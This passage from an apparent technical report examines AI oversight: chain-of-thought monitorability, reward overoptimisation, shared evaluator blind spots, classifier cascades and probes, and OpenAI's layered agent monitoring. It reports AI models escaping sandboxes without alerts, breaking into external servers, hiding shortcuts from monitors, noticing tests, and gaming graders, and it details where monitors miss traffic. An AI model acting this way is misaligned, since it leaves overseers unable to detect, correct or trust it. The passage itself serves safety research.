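| 1,600 | 1,600 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1,600 | 2,000 | 400 | 90% | 30% |

The informative cases are a weak monitor overseeing an equally weak model and a strong monitor overseeing a much stronger model. A test that compares only the two middle rows would show that the better monitor catches three times as much, but wouldn't explain the difference.

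Some monitors fail because they haven't been told what to look for, rather than because they lack capability. In Xu's test of leaked personal details, monitors that had the customer's true record but no rule for comparing it with the reply averaged 68.2%, against 100% with the rule. One scored 49% without the rule, no better than guessing. A developer who sees a monitor fail should check that it has been told what to look for before paying for a more capable one.

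### Overseen models that write down less

The usefulness of a weak monitor with plenty of time depends on how much of its reasoning the overseen model has to write down. OpenAI's 2025 study found that monitorability did not get materially worse in two large runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. But the study also warned that larger models might do more of their thinking in their activations, which a monitor that reads text can't see.

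*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes from AISI's pre-release tests that by late 2026 many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any working, while the highest figure for the models AISI had tested before was about 6 minutes.

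These are estimates of difficulty, similar to the measure in Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. That study used 43 benchmarks to estimate how long a person would typically need for a task that a model completes half the time without a chain of thought.

Suppose a harmful plan would take a person 20 minutes to work out. Nobody has established that the mathematics figures apply to planning, but if they did, an earlier model would usually have had to write out some of the steps, and even a weak monitor might have noticed them. GPT-6 Astra could often work out the plan without writing any of it down. The monitor would then have to infer the plan from the agent's actions, the task where extra thinking time helps it least.

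Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, looked for the causes in OpenAI's own models. They measured how well a model solves problems without a chain of thought, and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. A model was better at solving problems silently if its base model, the version that exists before any further training, had lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

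perplexity = exp(−average of ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

Lower perplexity is one of the main goals of training a larger model, so the loss of visible reasoning comes with ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collects further evidence for this link. Some changes to a network's design also reduce visible reasoning. The post mentions reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before it writes each word.

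Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over its reasoning. They describe both of their measures as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect that monitoring models through their chains of thought will get harder as models become more capable. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out of their reasoning in ordinary use.

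Monitors that read only actions are also becoming less effective. In the weakest of AISI's simulated sandboxes (closed environments that restrict what an agent can do), 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempted escapes succeeded without setting off an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complicated actions.

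Test results are also becoming a less certain guide to ordinary use. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Exame reports a November 2026 study in which OpenAI searched the writing of six models for suspicions that they were being tested. These appeared in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions examined in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, a monitor's recall in testing could be higher or lower than in ordinary use.

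AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or needs a long chain of reasoning. It sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

### Errors that the evaluator shares

Developers can avoid a large gap by using a monitor about as capable as the agent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes it as typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. But two highly capable models may make the same mistakes.

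Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are usually right, so they started from a measure that subtracts this expected agreement:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Here two models agree on a case if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose two evaluators each recognise 900 of 1,000 harmful cases. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of cases, including 10 that both miss. If they instead agree on 95%, k is 0.72 and both miss the same 75 cases. Goel and colleagues extended the measure to account for each model's confidence and to cover questions with several possible answers, where two models can be wrong in different ways.

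One study found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. It also had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for each model's accuracy.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41% against 51%). The link between similarity and favourable judgement was generally stronger for small judges, so using a weak evaluator doesn't avoid the problem. The questions tested knowledge and problem-solving, so the result may not carry over fully to judgements about harm.

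Whether to choose a strong evaluator can depend on which harms it misses as well as how often it fails. Suppose an overseen model gives dangerous medical advice in 100 of 10,000 replies because it has learned false information. A strong evaluator from the same family has learned the same false information behind 60 of those replies, so it misses them. It catches the other 40 and wrongly flags 4% of the good replies, or 396. A weaker evaluator from another family catches 85 but wrongly flags 15% of the good replies, or 1,485. The weaker evaluator catches more than twice as many dangerous replies, but it also raises about 24 extra false alarms for each additional one it catches.

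AISI raised the same concern about its test of GPT-6.2 Astra as a monitor of GPT-6 Astra, since models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Other developers' models would have been an obvious comparison, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full chains of thought. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

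## What happens when a model is trained against a limited evaluator

An evaluator that works well as a filter can fail as a training signal. Training, unlike filtering, leads the overseen model to write more of whatever scores well, including replies that score well by mistake.

Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one unusual kind of bad reply, to which it gives the highest possible score. One in 1,000 of the overseen model's replies is of this kind, so a filter using the reward model would let through one such reply for every 1,000 generated. If a developer instead generates 100 replies to each prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one, about 10% of the chosen replies will be bad. With 1,000 replies per prompt, about 63% will be. Reinforcement learning can go further because it changes the model itself. If each round of training doubles the odds of a bad reply, about half of all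 replies will be bad after ten rounds.

Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. Overoptimisation means continuing to raise the score after higher scores have stopped improving the model's real performance.

### An experiment with a stand-in for human judgement

To measure overoptimisation, researchers need to know how good the replies really are at every stage, and repeatedly asking people is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict which of two replies the gold model would score higher. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

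They did this in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n replies and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the language model. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A 12-million-parameter proxy ranked "A sponge" highest among 10 replies and a reply about a tornado highest among 100. The proxy scored the tornado reply at 0.90 and the sponge reply at 0.23, while the gold model scored them at −0.34 and 0.48. Among 30,000 replies, the proxy ranked one about a pothole highest. The gold model scored that reply at 0.55, above the correct answer, "A sponge", which shows that the gold model is an imperfect stand-in for a person.

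Averaged over many prompts, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe this, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the model from its starting point. They used

d = √KL,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the optimised model's replies. Here π(y) is the probability that the optimised model gives reply y, and π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model does. KL is 0 if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 0.8 when n is 4 and 2.4 when n is 1,000.

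Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score, R:

- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α represents the benefit of optimisation and β the damage that grows with distance, and their values differ between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it still held up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is probably wrong very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

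### Where the gold score peaks

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n sampling,

α − 2βd = 0, so d = α/(2β) and the highest gain is α²/(4β).

For reinforcement learning,

α − β ln d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1) and the highest gain is βe^(α/β − 1).

The gain falls back to zero at twice the peak distance for best-of-n sampling and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

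Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods. One value of α fitted proxies of every size for reinforcement learning, but α changed smoothly with size for best-of-n sampling. These changes in α and β roughly followed the logarithm of the parameter count. Gao and colleagues show the coefficients only in charts, so the table uses made-up values to illustrate the effect of a smaller β.

| | Small reward model | Large reward model |
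|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n: α and β | 0.6 and 0.20 | 0.6 and 0.12 |
| Distance at the peak | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Samples per prompt at the peak | about 25 | about 1,400 |
| Gold gain at the peak | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Reinforcement learning: α and β | 0.6 and 0.30 | 0.6 and 0.20 |
| Distance at the peak | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Gold gain at the peak | 0.82 | 1.48 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 7.4 | 20.1 |

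The distances for the two methods aren't comparable, because reinforcement learning moves the model much further for the same improvement. Under reinforcement learning, cutting β by a third moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 7.4, because β appears in the exponent. At 7.4, training against the small reward model has lost all its benefit, while training against the large one has just reached its best result. Any β above zero still produces a peak.

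A developer needs independent judgements of quality to find where the gold score peaks, because the evaluator's own score is still rising when the gold score starts to fall. The developer was using the evaluator to avoid collecting those judgements.

### Random errors and systematic ones

Random errors alone can't explain why the gold score falls. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions. Then the expected gain in true quality is the measured gain multiplied by

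Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

If the variance of the noise in the score is a third of the variance of quality, 75% of the measured gain is real. The rest is luck, but quality continues to improve as the score rises.

Quality falls only if the proxy's errors grow as the replies become less like its training examples. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the overseen model may then write answers far longer than anyone wants. Gao and colleagues think this kind of error is the main cause of β, and they interpret the smaller β of larger reward models as greater robustness.

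Overoptimisation also occurs when developers skip the separate reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning fits these methods too, and that models with less capacity rely more on simple features such as length. However, true reward doesn't rise and then fall under every kind of optimisation. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) works out when this pattern occurs in best-of-n sampling and similar methods, and also describes the reverse, in which true reward falls and then rises.

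### The limit set by training data

A reward model's mistakes depend on how many comparisons it learned from as well as on its size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added this to the 2022 laws. They found that the achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons in the reward model's training data and K is the largest KL that the developer allows. While K is the smaller of the two, further optimisation helps. Once K passes ln M, the data can't support any more improvement, and the developer risks overoptimisation. Doubling the useful K means squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to 1 million.

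Aouad and colleagues tested how the highest gold gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in that gain. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40%.

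A larger evaluator may still help, even though their theoretical upper limit applies to an evaluator of any size. The theory assumes that the quality of each reply is unrelated to the quality of every other, so an evaluator can learn nothing about replies it hasn't compared. A large language model, however, starts with background knowledge that can help it judge new replies. The experiments used only best-of-n sampling and a way of reweighting existing replies, so they don't show whether the law holds when training changes the overseen model.

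The 2022 study suggests that the benefit of a larger reward model depends on the amount of training data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, larger ones generally improved faster.

### Equally accurate evaluators can teach opposite habits

Two reward models with the same accuracy can lead to very different behaviour. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built one reward model from Qwen and another from Llama, matched so that each was right on 79.8% of held-out comparisons. They used each to train small Qwen and Llama language models, then asked the trained models factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

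| Language model | Reward model | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before this training) | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None (before this training) | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, so the language models invented more of it. The Llama reward model gave higher scores to signs of diligence, and the language models learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. A developer who compared the two reward models only by accuracy would have had no warning of either behavior.

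Wang, Du and colleagues also measured how much of the rise in score was real. Their index is

1 − (gain in gold score / gain in proxy score),

with both scores on the same scale. By the end of training it was between 0.41 and 0.66, so roughly half of the apparent improvement was empty. The gold score mostly levelled off without falling, which they attribute to a penalty that training applied for moving away from the starting model. Gao and colleagues had used no such penalty in most of their experiments. When they did add one, it had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping early.

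Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, offer a general explanation called the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. What people want from a reply depends on many things, including truthfulness, tone and safety. An evaluator compresses these into a score, so very different replies, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, may both get full marks. Strong optimisation then pushes the overseen model towards behaviour that scores well and is easier than doing the task. If developers also update the evaluator during training, the evaluator and the model may converge on shared blind spots.

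Compression and the cells of indistinguishable cases described earlier explain why an evaluator has blind spots, but they don't determine which bad behaviours training will strengthen. In the experiment with Qwen and Llama, both reward models gave about the same score to a reply whether or not it accepted a user's wrong suggestion, and training barely changed how often the trained models accepted such suggestions. When good and bad behaviour score the same, the scores don't directly favour the bad, although training may still strengthen it if it is easier to learn. Errors that give bad behaviour a higher score are more dangerous because training then directly rewards it.

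The hypothesis also covers problems that a more capable evaluator wouldn't fix. An agent may exploit the evaluator's bias toward long answers, invent plausible reasoning, or insert text that sways an AI judge. It may also tamper with its environment, for instance by rewriting the software tests it is supposed to pass. An evaluator that receives only the test results can't detect this, whatever its size.

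### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which could easily have been mistaken for success. But the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

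The model could avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about fewer of them. If the two percentages are shares of all the shortcuts it took, a monitor that relied on the model to mention them could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the lower figure and 63.6% at the higher one. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

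A larger evaluator might have made this worse. If it had recognised subtler references to a shortcut, the model could have avoided the penalty only by leaving those out too. An evaluator that checked the work itself would have been more useful, because the score would not have depended on whether the model mentioned a shortcut. The accident is a reason to keep the chain of thought for monitoring and base the training signal on other evidence.

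### Learning what the grader wants

Training could also teach a model the more general habit of working out what its grader will reward and doing that. This habit is hard to detect in ordinary tests because the behaviour that the grader rewards usually also serves the user.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They taught each version that its grader rewarded one behavior and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it chose. Later versions more often chose the behavior the grader rewarded.

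A model with this habit could exploit an evaluator's mistakes in situations it never met in training, provided it can predict those mistakes. The study covers one run of an older model without safety training. It shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the habit, but not how common it is in the models people use.

### Whether a larger evaluator solves the problem

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on evaluator size. At each training step in its experiments, a language model wrote two short stories for a prompt, a judge chose one, and training made that kind of story more likely. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter judge trained on Reddit votes. The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter writer and judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first.

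| Judge's parameters | Highest gold Elo rating | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1,488 | 420 |
| 8 billion | 1,549 | 460 |
| 14 billion | 1,719 | 430 |

The writer trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge peaked 231 points higher than the one trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge, so the gold model would rate its stories higher in about 79% of comparisons. Using a judge larger than the writer therefore still helped. Larger judges didn't clearly delay the peak, but the records end at about step 460, and the ratings might have risen further after that. Each result comes from a single training run.

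High gold ratings didn't guarantee good writing. When gold ratings peaked for the 4-billion-parameter judge, 94% of the stories began with the same line. The gold model compared only two stories at a time, so it couldn't detect repetition across the whole collection.

Overoptimisation was clearer with judges that reasoned before answering. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer trained against a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 by that judge's rating but fell from 803 to 501 by the gold rating. The gold rating was 577 ten steps before step 460, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

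These reasoning judges were more accurate than the others on a fixed set of story pairs, yet they led to a lower gold peak in seven of eight comparisons. The gold model answered without reasoning, which may have favoured judges of the same kind. When a different model compared stories from the two kinds of training, the result was close to a tie, 42 to 38. Accuracy also did not predict which version of one reasoning judge gave the best training signal. Training against a version that was right 79.2% of the time produced a better writer than training against a later version with 82.3% accuracy.

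The size of the overseen model matters too, though the evidence conflicts. With the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the gold rating peaked at about step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter writer, at step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter one, and near the end of training for smaller ones. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both.

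Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, brings together results on how risks change with scale. For reward hacking, the table lists evidence in every direction:

- More capable agents often exploit badly specified rewards.
- Larger reward models lead to higher gold scores, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained directly on preferences overoptimises less than a 1-billion one.
- The size of the overseen model has little effect in the 2022 comparison of two sizes.

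Much of the apparent conflict comes from treating growth in the evaluator and growth in the overseen agent as the same thing. A larger evaluator tends to help, but a more capable agent can cancel some of the benefit. Most of the comparisons in Canale's table cover only two to five model sizes, and Canale's own experiments don't measure reward hacking.

A developer can also retrain the evaluator on fresh judgements as the overseen model changes. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, Gao and colleagues calculate that the gold gain becomes

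R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

This assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances can be added together. In the made-up example for reinforcement learning, two stages with the small reward model would give a gain of 1.54 at a distance of 7.4, slightly more than the 1.48 from one stage with the large model. Real gains are likely to be smaller after the first few rounds. Wang, Tian and colleagues cite a study by Wolf and colleagues in which retraining slowed overoptimisation but helped less each time.

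The evidence so far suggests that a larger evaluator raises the best achievable result, and the 2022 laws imply that it also moves the peak further out. The evidence doesn't show that any evaluator is large enough to remove the peak. Gao and colleagues also say that the language models they tested couldn't deliberately manipulate a reward model, and that their laws may not hold for models that can.

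## How weak evaluators can be combined with stronger ones or given help

A developer can use a weak evaluator for routine screening and send suspicious cases to a strong one, or have both judge the same material. If no stronger evaluator is available, the developer can make the weak one's task easier, for example by breaking a hard judgement into simple questions.

### Screening in stages

In a cascade, a cheap evaluator reads every exchange and escalates the ones it suspects to a more expensive evaluator, which decides whether to block them. The expensive evaluator never sees a harm that the cheap one passes, so the first stage limits the recall of the whole cascade. If the first stage catches 95% of harms, the second catches 90%, and their errors are independent, the cascade catches

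0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%.

A perfect second stage would raise recall only to 95%. If the two stages' errors aren't independent, recall with the actual second stage lies between 85% (the stages miss entirely different harms) and 90% (the second stage also misses everything the first one misses).

A cascade reduces false alarms because it blocks an exchange only if both stages flag it. Suppose the first stage escalates 10% of harmless exchanges and the second wrongly blocks 1% of those. The cascade then blocks only 0.1% of harmless exchanges. The developer can therefore set a low threshold for the first stage and accept many false alarms there in return for high recall.

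The average cost per exchange is

c₁ + e × c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running each stage once and e is the share of exchanges that the first stage escalates.

### Two evaluators side by side

If two evaluators judge every exchange and either can block it, a harm gets through only when both miss it. Two evaluators that each miss 10% of harms together miss 1% if their errors are independent, and 10% if their errors are identical. In general, they miss

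m² + ρm(1 − m),

where m is the miss rate of each evaluator and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 10% and ρ at 0.5, they miss 5.5%. Models trained on similar data often share errors, so a pair of evaluators may add much less protection than their separate miss rates suggest.

Letting either evaluator block an exchange also increases false alarms. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless exchanges, the pair flags up to 2%. Requiring both to agree would reduce false alarms, but recall would fall to 81% if their errors were independent. Averaging the two scores is a compromise, since a high harm score from one evaluator can outweigh a slightly low score from the other.

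These calculations apply to harms that arise without any effort to avoid detection. An attacker can keep rewording a request until it passes both evaluators, so developers also pay people to try to defeat their systems, a practice called red-teaming.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) describes a redesign of the classifiers that stop Anthropic's Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. A reply can look harmless without the question, so the redesign uses an exchange classifier, which evaluates both together. It used 50% more compute than the previous pair.

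To reduce the cost, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the main one. The small classifier costs about a third as much and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the main classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.433 units,

and the first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of the total. Even a free second stage would reduce the bill by only 23%.

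This version used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Part of that saving came from an updated main classifier, which would have used 3 times less compute even if run on all traffic. The cascade itself therefore reduced compute by a factor of only about 1.8.

Because the first stage accounted for most of the remaining computation, the final version replaces the small classifier with a linear activation probe, which reuses Claude's activations from every layer. For example, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, would need about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

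The probe has to give a score while Claude is still writing, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a reply opens with ordinary safety advice and ends with instructions for making a weapon, the label "harmful" covers the advice too. Ordinary training would teach the probe to be suspicious of safety advice. Cunningham and colleagues avoided this by averaging the probe's raw score over 16 tokens and weighting each position in the text by

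wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / (the sum of exp(zₛ/τ) over all positions s),

where zₜ is the averaged score at position t and τ is a constant, set to 1. A position with a score of 3 then has about 3,000 times the weight of one with a score of −5. The probe pays almost no penalty for passing the safety advice, but a large one for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange.

When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, the exchange goes to the main classifier. The final score combines the two:

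0.55 × the probe's score + 0.45 × the classifier's score.

The design is therefore partly a cascade and partly a pair of evaluators running side by side. It works well because the probe and the main classifier make different mistakes. On about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the main classifier's than the small classifier's did. Combining the probe with the main classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. The researchers chose the weights on the same exchanges they used for testing, which may slightly overstate the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

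In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. Because the probe needs almost no compute, the system uses about 0.055 units of compute per exchange, an eighth of the 0.433 units used by the cascade of two classifiers.

### What the red-teaming found

Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A method worked on a question if the answer met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on at least six of the questions.

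| System | Cost relative to previous system | Real traffic refused | Red-team attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100% | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150% | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

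The final system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier alone. Its refusal rate is far below the original 2025 system's 0.38%, though slightly above the rates of the two intermediate versions.

The evidence that it is also the most secure is weaker, because it rests on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the previous system's rate, red-teamers would have found about 3.7 on average, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The systems also protected different Claude models, and the researchers changed the questions and red-teamers' payments between some of the tests.

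In about 1,700 hours of work on the final system, nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. Nobody in the paid programme found one for the cascade of two classifiers either, but experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### How good a probe must be to go first

A probe that performs about as well as guard models can still be a poor first stage. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a probe, a neural network with 12.6 million parameters, to read the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It ran in under a millisecond, and its F1 scores on the public datasets BeaverTails (82.7) and AEGIS 2.0 (83.5) were close to those of guard models with 7 billion parameters.

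The probe's recall on both datasets was only 81.4%. Adding a second-stage classifier that catches 90% of the harms it receives would give a cascade with a recall of 73%. To raise that, a developer would have to lower the probe's threshold and run the classifier more often. The probe's recall was 98.5% on a third dataset, but Khatri and colleagues used only that dataset's plainly worded prompts and left out those with disguised intent.

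Google also uses probes as the first stage of a cascade, to detect help with cyberattacks. According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026), a post on LessWrong, Google's probes read one middle layer and judge only the user's input, while Anthropic's read every layer and judge the reply too. Known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google tested. According to the post, cyberattacks are the harder subject, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's design is better.

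Both companies built these systems to detect misuse by people, but probes can also be used to look for misbehaviour by the model itself. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that an internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes can detect it. Goodfire sells tools for inspecting models, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

### OpenAI's four layers

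OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a cascade for monitoring the company's own agents. Each layer uses more computing power and has more evidence than the one before.

| Layer | Evaluator | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Activation probes | The agent's internal activations |
| 1 | Reviewer model | Recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools |
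| 2 | Investigative agent | The agent's full history, and evidence it gathers by running code in an isolated environment |
| 3 | Automated investigation | Network logs, system records and earlier incidents |

OpenAI sets the probes to catch as much misbehaviour as possible, even if that means more false alarms. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a random 5% of the traffic the probes don't flag also goes to the reviewer, because OpenAI is still testing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

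The sample is mainly useful for letting OpenAI estimate how many violations the probes miss. If the sample covers 5% of what the probes don't flag and the reviewer finds 5 violations in it, the probes have probably missed about 100, though with so few cases the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 230. The estimate also leaves out any violations the reviewer fails to recognise. The sample barely improves recall. If the probes catch 90% of violations, the sample adds 5% of the remaining 10%, so 90.5% reach the reviewer.

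Internal Codex traffic and reinforcement learning runs for the most advanced models skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, attributes this to "the sensitivity of the probes". That could mean the probes miss too much for such important traffic, or that they flag so much of it that screening barely reduces the reviewer's work. Skipping the probes lets the reviewer catch problems they would have missed, but OpenAI has to run the reviewer on all of this traffic.

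The reviewer checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The monitor that OpenAI used in March 2026 waited until a session had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). OpenAI added monitoring of whole sequences of actions after a model that kept working for long periods failed in ways that earlier tests hadn't revealed, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

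Layer 2 has separate investigators for security incidents, such as an agent breaking out of its isolated environment, and for behaviour that may only deserve research. Layer 3 handles sensitive work. Its main strength is comparing the agent's account with records from outside the conversation, so an agent that writes a convincing excuse would also have to alter those records.

OpenAI tested the new system on an incident from July 2026, in which its agents escaped from a security test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the company replayed the agents' behaviour, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in. But OpenAI had no monitors for misaligned behaviour running on those tests in July, as Diario TI notes, so the original failure was in coverage, and better evaluators would not have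 helped.

Better evidence comes from September, when a model in training reached the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, Business Today reports. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for its most advanced models while it strengthened the isolation.

### Traffic that no evaluator reads

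Traffic that skips monitoring reduces recall just as a weak first stage does. METR and Redwood Research tested an earlier version of OpenAI's system in July and August 2026. They found that about 10% of the Codex traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026). If that traffic contained 10% of harms, a cascade with 85.5% recall on everything else would catch only 77% overall. An agent could also postpone review indefinitely by never handing control back to the user. OpenAI says it has fixed most of these flaws.

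Anthropic reviews its internal traffic after the fact, with monitors that are weaker than the models they watch. For part of this traffic, it reviews only a random 0.2% sample, so an incident that left traces in 100 transcripts would have an 18% chance of appearing in the sample. In tests by METR, very basic attempts at manipulation also fooled Anthropic's monitors.

A correct alert is useful only if it prompts action in time. OpenAI's most urgent alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, and some can pause an agent automatically. But outside the training of its most advanced models, alerts reach people only during working hours. Diario TI reports that OpenAI has turned off alerts for internal Codex traffic.

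OpenAI also doesn't use these monitors' flags to train the model. It keeps flagged examples and leaves their rewards unchanged, so that the model doesn't learn to hide what the monitors detect. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning shows why this precaution matters.

### Breaking a verdict into small questions

A weak model may answer several simple questions correctly and still combine the answers wrongly. *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having a program combine the language model's answers. The model first turns the user's instructions into a list of facts to check. Code extracts any facts that the agent's log states in a fixed format, such as prices. The model answers the remaining questions, seeing only the relevant part of the log for each. It then writes the rules in Dafny, a language for formal proofs, and the Z3 solver checks whether the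 facts satisfy them.

In their example, a user asks an agent to book a trip to Paris for at most $800 and adds that, if the trip includes a flight, the hotel must start on the day of arrival. The agent books a flight for $450 that arrives on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The program checks two conditions:

- total cost ≤ budget: 750 ≤ 800, which is true
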